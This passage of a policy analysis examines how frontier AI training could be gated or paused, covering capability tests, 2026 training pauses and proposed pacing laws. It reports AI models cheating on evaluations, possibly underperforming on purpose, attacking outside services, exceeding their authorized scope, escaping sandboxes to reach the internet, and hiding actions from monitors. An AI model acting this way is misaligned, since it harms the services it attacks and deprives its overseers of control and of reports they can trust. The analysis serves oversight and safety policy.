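| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
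| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

To rule out success by a determined attacker, testers therefore have to make many more attempts than the attacker would. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its networks, so 300 attempts could use 30 billion. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and its result applies only to the task and set-up tested, not to a different network or to the same network with better tools.

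### When a test runs out of hard tasks

At the other end of the scale, a model can do so well that the test no longer measures it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

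| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, though this rate is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. At that pace, a 24-fold increase would take more than a year and a half. If a rule required training to stop at a time horizon of 50 hours, whether it stopped would depend on how the test was scored.

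METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This reasoning is sensible for a model that follows the trend, but part of a gate's purpose is to catch models that depart from it.

Cheating caused so much trouble because the test has few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. AISI has reached a similar limit with its main set of cyber tests, where Mythos Preview solved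 the six longest tasks every time, even under a tight token limit.

Longer tasks would help, but METR has to time people doing them. Lee estimates that one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run. Finding experienced programmers who can spare four working weeks is harder. A company would need these tasks ready before the run began, and it should set its warning threshold within the range where the test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

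### Tests that outlast the run

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help. Researchers can test whether a model would enable a novice to do dangerous laboratory work by giving it to some volunteers, withholding it from others, and comparing their results in the lab. Hong and colleagues published a randomized biology trial with 153 participants in February 2026. The trial ran for months, and by the time the results came out, newer models had overtaken the mid-2025 models it used.

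Developers cannot wait that long at a gate unless they stop training in the meantime. In the 100-day example, even a 60-day trial that began on the first day would end ten days after the model became dangerous, and its results would apply to the model as it was on day one. Developers therefore have to rely on quick substitutes, such as written exams about laboratory methods. Slow trials can still be used to check those substitutes. If volunteers gain little from a model that does very well on the exam, the exam is a poor warning of danger, and developers can replace it before the next training run.

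*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety. It calls for more precise and repeatable measurement, partly to reduce the need for large safety margins.

### Showing that an ability is absent

When a model completes an attack and the testers have ruled out cheating, they know it can do so under the test's conditions. In AISI's test, the networks had no active defenders, the model started with access, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts therefore showed that it could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could break into a well-defended one.

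A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. The early Mythos checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial plant's control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned that the result did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Its scores on the networks were also still rising when it reached the token limit. GPT-5.5 did not consistently solve one of AISI's long tasks under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a low score may reflect deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability.

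Further training adds to the uncertainty because it can create abilities that a test of the unfinished model cannot find. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates this kind of training from training that makes an existing but unreliable behavior reliable. A short fine-tune, or many attempts at the same problem, may reveal an unreliable behavior. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, already solved some of its competition problems before RL, so a test at that stage could have detected the ability.

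*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that different post-training runs on the same pretrained model tend to improve performance on the same problems. To predict what a new run will improve, it recommends testing the pretrained model and one existing post-trained version a few dozen times on each problem. The forecast is rough, since the correlation between the gains of two versions from different families was typically 0.50 for one pretrained model and 0.33 for another. Developers cannot use this method on a newly pretrained frontier model, when the uncertainty is greatest, because it has no earlier post-trained versions.

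A developer also has to retest a model after training that doesn't deal with the dangerous subject. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyberattack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A low score on a cyberattack test may therefore be out of date after a long stretch of ordinary programming practice.

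Because tests can miss dangerous abilities, it matters whether a company's rule lets training continue until a test finds such an ability or stops training until the developer has shown that the ability is absent. Under the first rule, a missed ability lets training continue. That can also happen under the second, but a weak or inconclusive test is no longer enough to let the run proceed. OpenAI's goal of a safety case before each frontier RL run is a rule of the second kind. Tests alone could show only that one checkpoint failed particular tasks after a stated amount of fine-tuning and a stated number of attempts. To argue that the model will stay safe through the next stage of training, the developer would need other evidence, such as forecasts from smaller runs or proof that its containment would hold if the tests were wrong.

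## Stopping or slowing a run once a limit is reached

Even a reliable warning prevents harm only if someone able to stop the run does so and the stop achieves its purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training for safety reasons in 2026, so the evidence now includes what companies have done when worried, as well as what they have promised to do.

### The pauses of 2026

Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

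OpenAI then stopped using its most advanced models for research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, and decided case by case which other jobs could resume. On August 7 it also found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra was not involved in the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

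On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives August 28 as the end of that hold.

About three weeks later, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2. This looks like a misprint for September 20, since the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal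 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks) for several weeks.

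In November Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the company, reports that the start moved from November to January and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. It also reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting | Who decided |
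|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer RL pause | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra was at the Critical level | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The same | The start of the run | Until August 28 | Evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and models behaved as intended | OpenAI |
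| OpenAI, September pause | A research model reached the internet | RL training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repair of flaws found by attacking its own systems; no internet access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authorized scope | Public release planned for October | Indefinite | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, RL environments | Probably the break-ins by its own models | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Unclear | Anthropic |
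| Anthropic, next model | General concern about security and alignment | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic |

No compute figure triggered any of these decisions. Tests contributed to OpenAI's measures in August and to its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The evidence about Astra is closest to the kind a gate would have to rely on, because OpenAI slowed work on the model before the model had attacked anyone, as far as the company has disclosed. OpenAI called this evidence preliminary and did not say in its August announcement whether the evidence came from a scheduled test.

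OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the finding about Astra came less than three weeks after OpenAI had traced the July attack to its own agents, so nobody can tell how much work the company would have stopped because of a test alone.

The two companies stopped most of the other work only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations, and the September model had reached the internet. So companies do stop when their own models cause an incident, but by then the safety margin is gone.

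### How the September pause ended

OpenAI spent the September pause attacking its own defenses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents exploited misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software to escape from sandboxes in the company's research environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

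One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use on October 1, this time with no internet access for frontier training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

The pause was useful because OpenAI found and closed real escape routes. It also showed how much the August repairs had left unfixed. OpenAI had described new network controls in August, designed so that one compromised job could not reach the internet by itself, but in September a configuration error was enough to let that happen.

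OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided for itself when it had met that condition. It announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks afterward, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

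### Pledges to pause and what replaced them

None of these companies was keeping a promise when it paused. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios reported that it withdrew the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

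That condition leaves little of the original pledge. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a lead that obliged it to stop. The obligation is weakest in a close race, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic later delayed its next model anyway, so a company can act cautiously without a pledge, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

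OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before frontier RL runs would make stopping the default, because a run would not go ahead unless the developer could make the safety case for it.

Suppose a developer estimates a 5 percent chance that a model escapes from its sandbox during a run, and a 10 percent chance that the monitors miss an escape. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to hide. If every model that escaped could also hide from the monitors, the chance would be 5 percent. A safety case that treated the two safeguards as independent could therefore understate the risk by up to a factor of ten.

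A safety case written in August would probably have relied on OpenAI's new network controls, and would have been wrong about them. It could still have helped, because reviewers can try to disprove a written claim that no single error can give a model internet access. When OpenAI set its agents to look for the escape routes, they found them within 11 days. If OpenAI had required the same exercise before restarting in August, it might have prevented the September escape.

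OpenAI already makes stopping the default in a narrower situation. Its monitoring system examines every token that a model generates and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is far better than the week or so that OpenAI took to trace the July attack, but monitoring can miss an ability that the model isn't using.

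### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The threshold is therefore a deadline for safeguards, and crossing it does not by itself stop a training run.

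In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

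METR then examined the question itself. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes, its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

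| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the company's index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same data under other methods of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

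After the study came out, METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger Zvi, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. She presented this as her own reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy, and METR's published conclusions do not include it.

Whether progress has reached Anthropic's threshold of 2 depends partly on whether all acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If overall progress is twice as fast, it meets the threshold, but AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one (or 1.7, if the shares are taken on a logarithmic scale), which is below it. The interval from the benchmark data, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the threshold has been reached. Because the threshold is so hard to measure, the safeguards should be in place well before the best estimate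 reaches 2.

Outsiders can't check the calculation in detail. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. In a reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

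METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's case about automated research. Part of that case was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

On November 30, Anthropic announced steps that included the 14-day wait before research use of a new model and the delay to pretraining. Anthropic is also keeping new frontier models off general release until it is better at detecting misuse. These steps slow the process that METR measured. Amodei presented them as first steps toward the legislation he wants, and did not say that a crossed threshold had prompted them.

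### What a stop leaves behind

A stopped run leaves its last checkpoint on disk, and a thief who copies it gets the result of all the training up to that point. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anthropic gave stronger protection of its next model's weights as one reason for its delay. Without such protection, someone could steal a dangerous unfinished model from a stopped run and continue training it.

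The developer can also keep using the model internally. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these models caused the acceleration that METR found. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The overall pace rose much less, which suggests that such self-reports are a poor measure. Still, they show why keeping a model off the market may do little to slow development of the next one.

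A waiting period directly limits internal use of a new model. Anthropic was finishing a new model every month or two, so a 14-day wait leaves staff several weeks to use each model before the next arrives. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. With a wait that long, at Anthropic's recent pace, the next model would often finish training before staff could use the previous one. Even if training took no time, each model could help build the next only four to six times a year. Anthropic exempts safety work from its wait, which is sensible but hard to police, because a tool for finding faults in a model can also help improve it.

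After a run stops, engineers can still train the checkpoint. If the stop applies only to pretraining, they can add reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's two-week pause covered RL on models intended for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. A stop would therefore also have to limit what staff may do with the checkpoint, perhaps by restricting access to the weights and allowing only the training that testers need for elicitation.

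A company can avoid some of this trouble by holding back a run before it starts. OpenAI did this with its largest RL run and Anthropic with its next pretraining run, so neither had a half-trained model on disk or had used weeks of processor time on a run that might never finish. But the company has to decide before it can see what the run would produce. Holding back the start can delay the move from one model to the next, but it doesn't help when an ability appears halfway through a run.

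### The case for binding limits

All the stops of 2026 were voluntary, and the companies could end them whenever they liked. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down together. First, he said, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, he argued, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

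Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

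On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor who discovered that a company had ignored its own limit would have no legal power under it to stop the run.

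Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined a law based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the plan, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) give the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
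- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would observe the waiting period before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The power to block training and the safety thresholds would both be gates, unlike the screens in current American law. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the new law.

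Others besides Anthropic support preparing some limit of this kind. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. OpenAI has said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

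### Objections from rivalry, distrust and urgency

A company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If the company that stops is also the more careful one, its caution puts a less careful company ahead.

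This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary pauses, and the best reply is a rule that binds everyone. If the law makes all frontier developers wait 60 days, none loses ground to another by waiting. Companies may be unable to arrange this themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The objection doesn't rule out every voluntary pause, since OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days in September and remained a leading company.

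American law would not bind China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Neither reaction suggests that the two countries will soon agree on a joint limit.

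Amodei thinks the United States has time for some delay. He estimates that its frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A complete stop of six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size, and a stop of 60 to 90 days would use up a sixth to a half. A waiting period would use up less, because it restricts only one use of a new model. But the delay would recur with every generation of models, so the lead could not absorb it indefinitely.

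That is why Amodei combines pacing with measures to slow Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation. Preventing theft and distillation matters most here. A developer that depends on copying American models has less to copy when those models improve more slowly, so it would not automatically overtake them. But if it can steal a checkpoint from a paused run, the pause gives it time to catch up.

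Some critics distrust both the companies and the people who would check them. Hot Air argues that Anthropic wants regulation carried out by institutions with financial and personal ties to the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep competitors out.

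The events of 2026 support part of this criticism. Anthropic chose what the public could read of METR's evidence, and OpenAI restarted training on its own judgment. But both are reasons to take such decisions away from the companies, and Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, although they give it access and free use of their models. A legislature worried about ties between evaluators and developers could leave the testing to government agencies, which Amodei's plan allows. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei would make them follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model. This limits arbitrary decisions, but the run continues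 while officials complete the process.

Independent evaluators also need enough access to find what a company would prefer to hide. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI but says neither company has given them full employee access, partly to protect its intellectual property. He doubts required risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and a separate policy of its own.

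Other critics think pacing does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. The rate of progress that METR found somewhat supports their argument. If Anthropic's models improve at twice the earlier rate and the company loses six full weeks of the year, the remaining 46 weeks still produce almost as much progress as 1.8 years did at the earlier rate. The real delay affects only pretraining, so it slows progress less than that.

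Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose large benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. Fist and Khan are less certain how close the danger is. They recommend preparing now to slow development later, with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. That answers the objection only if governments can act quickly once the evidence is stronger. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but Zvi points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out in time.
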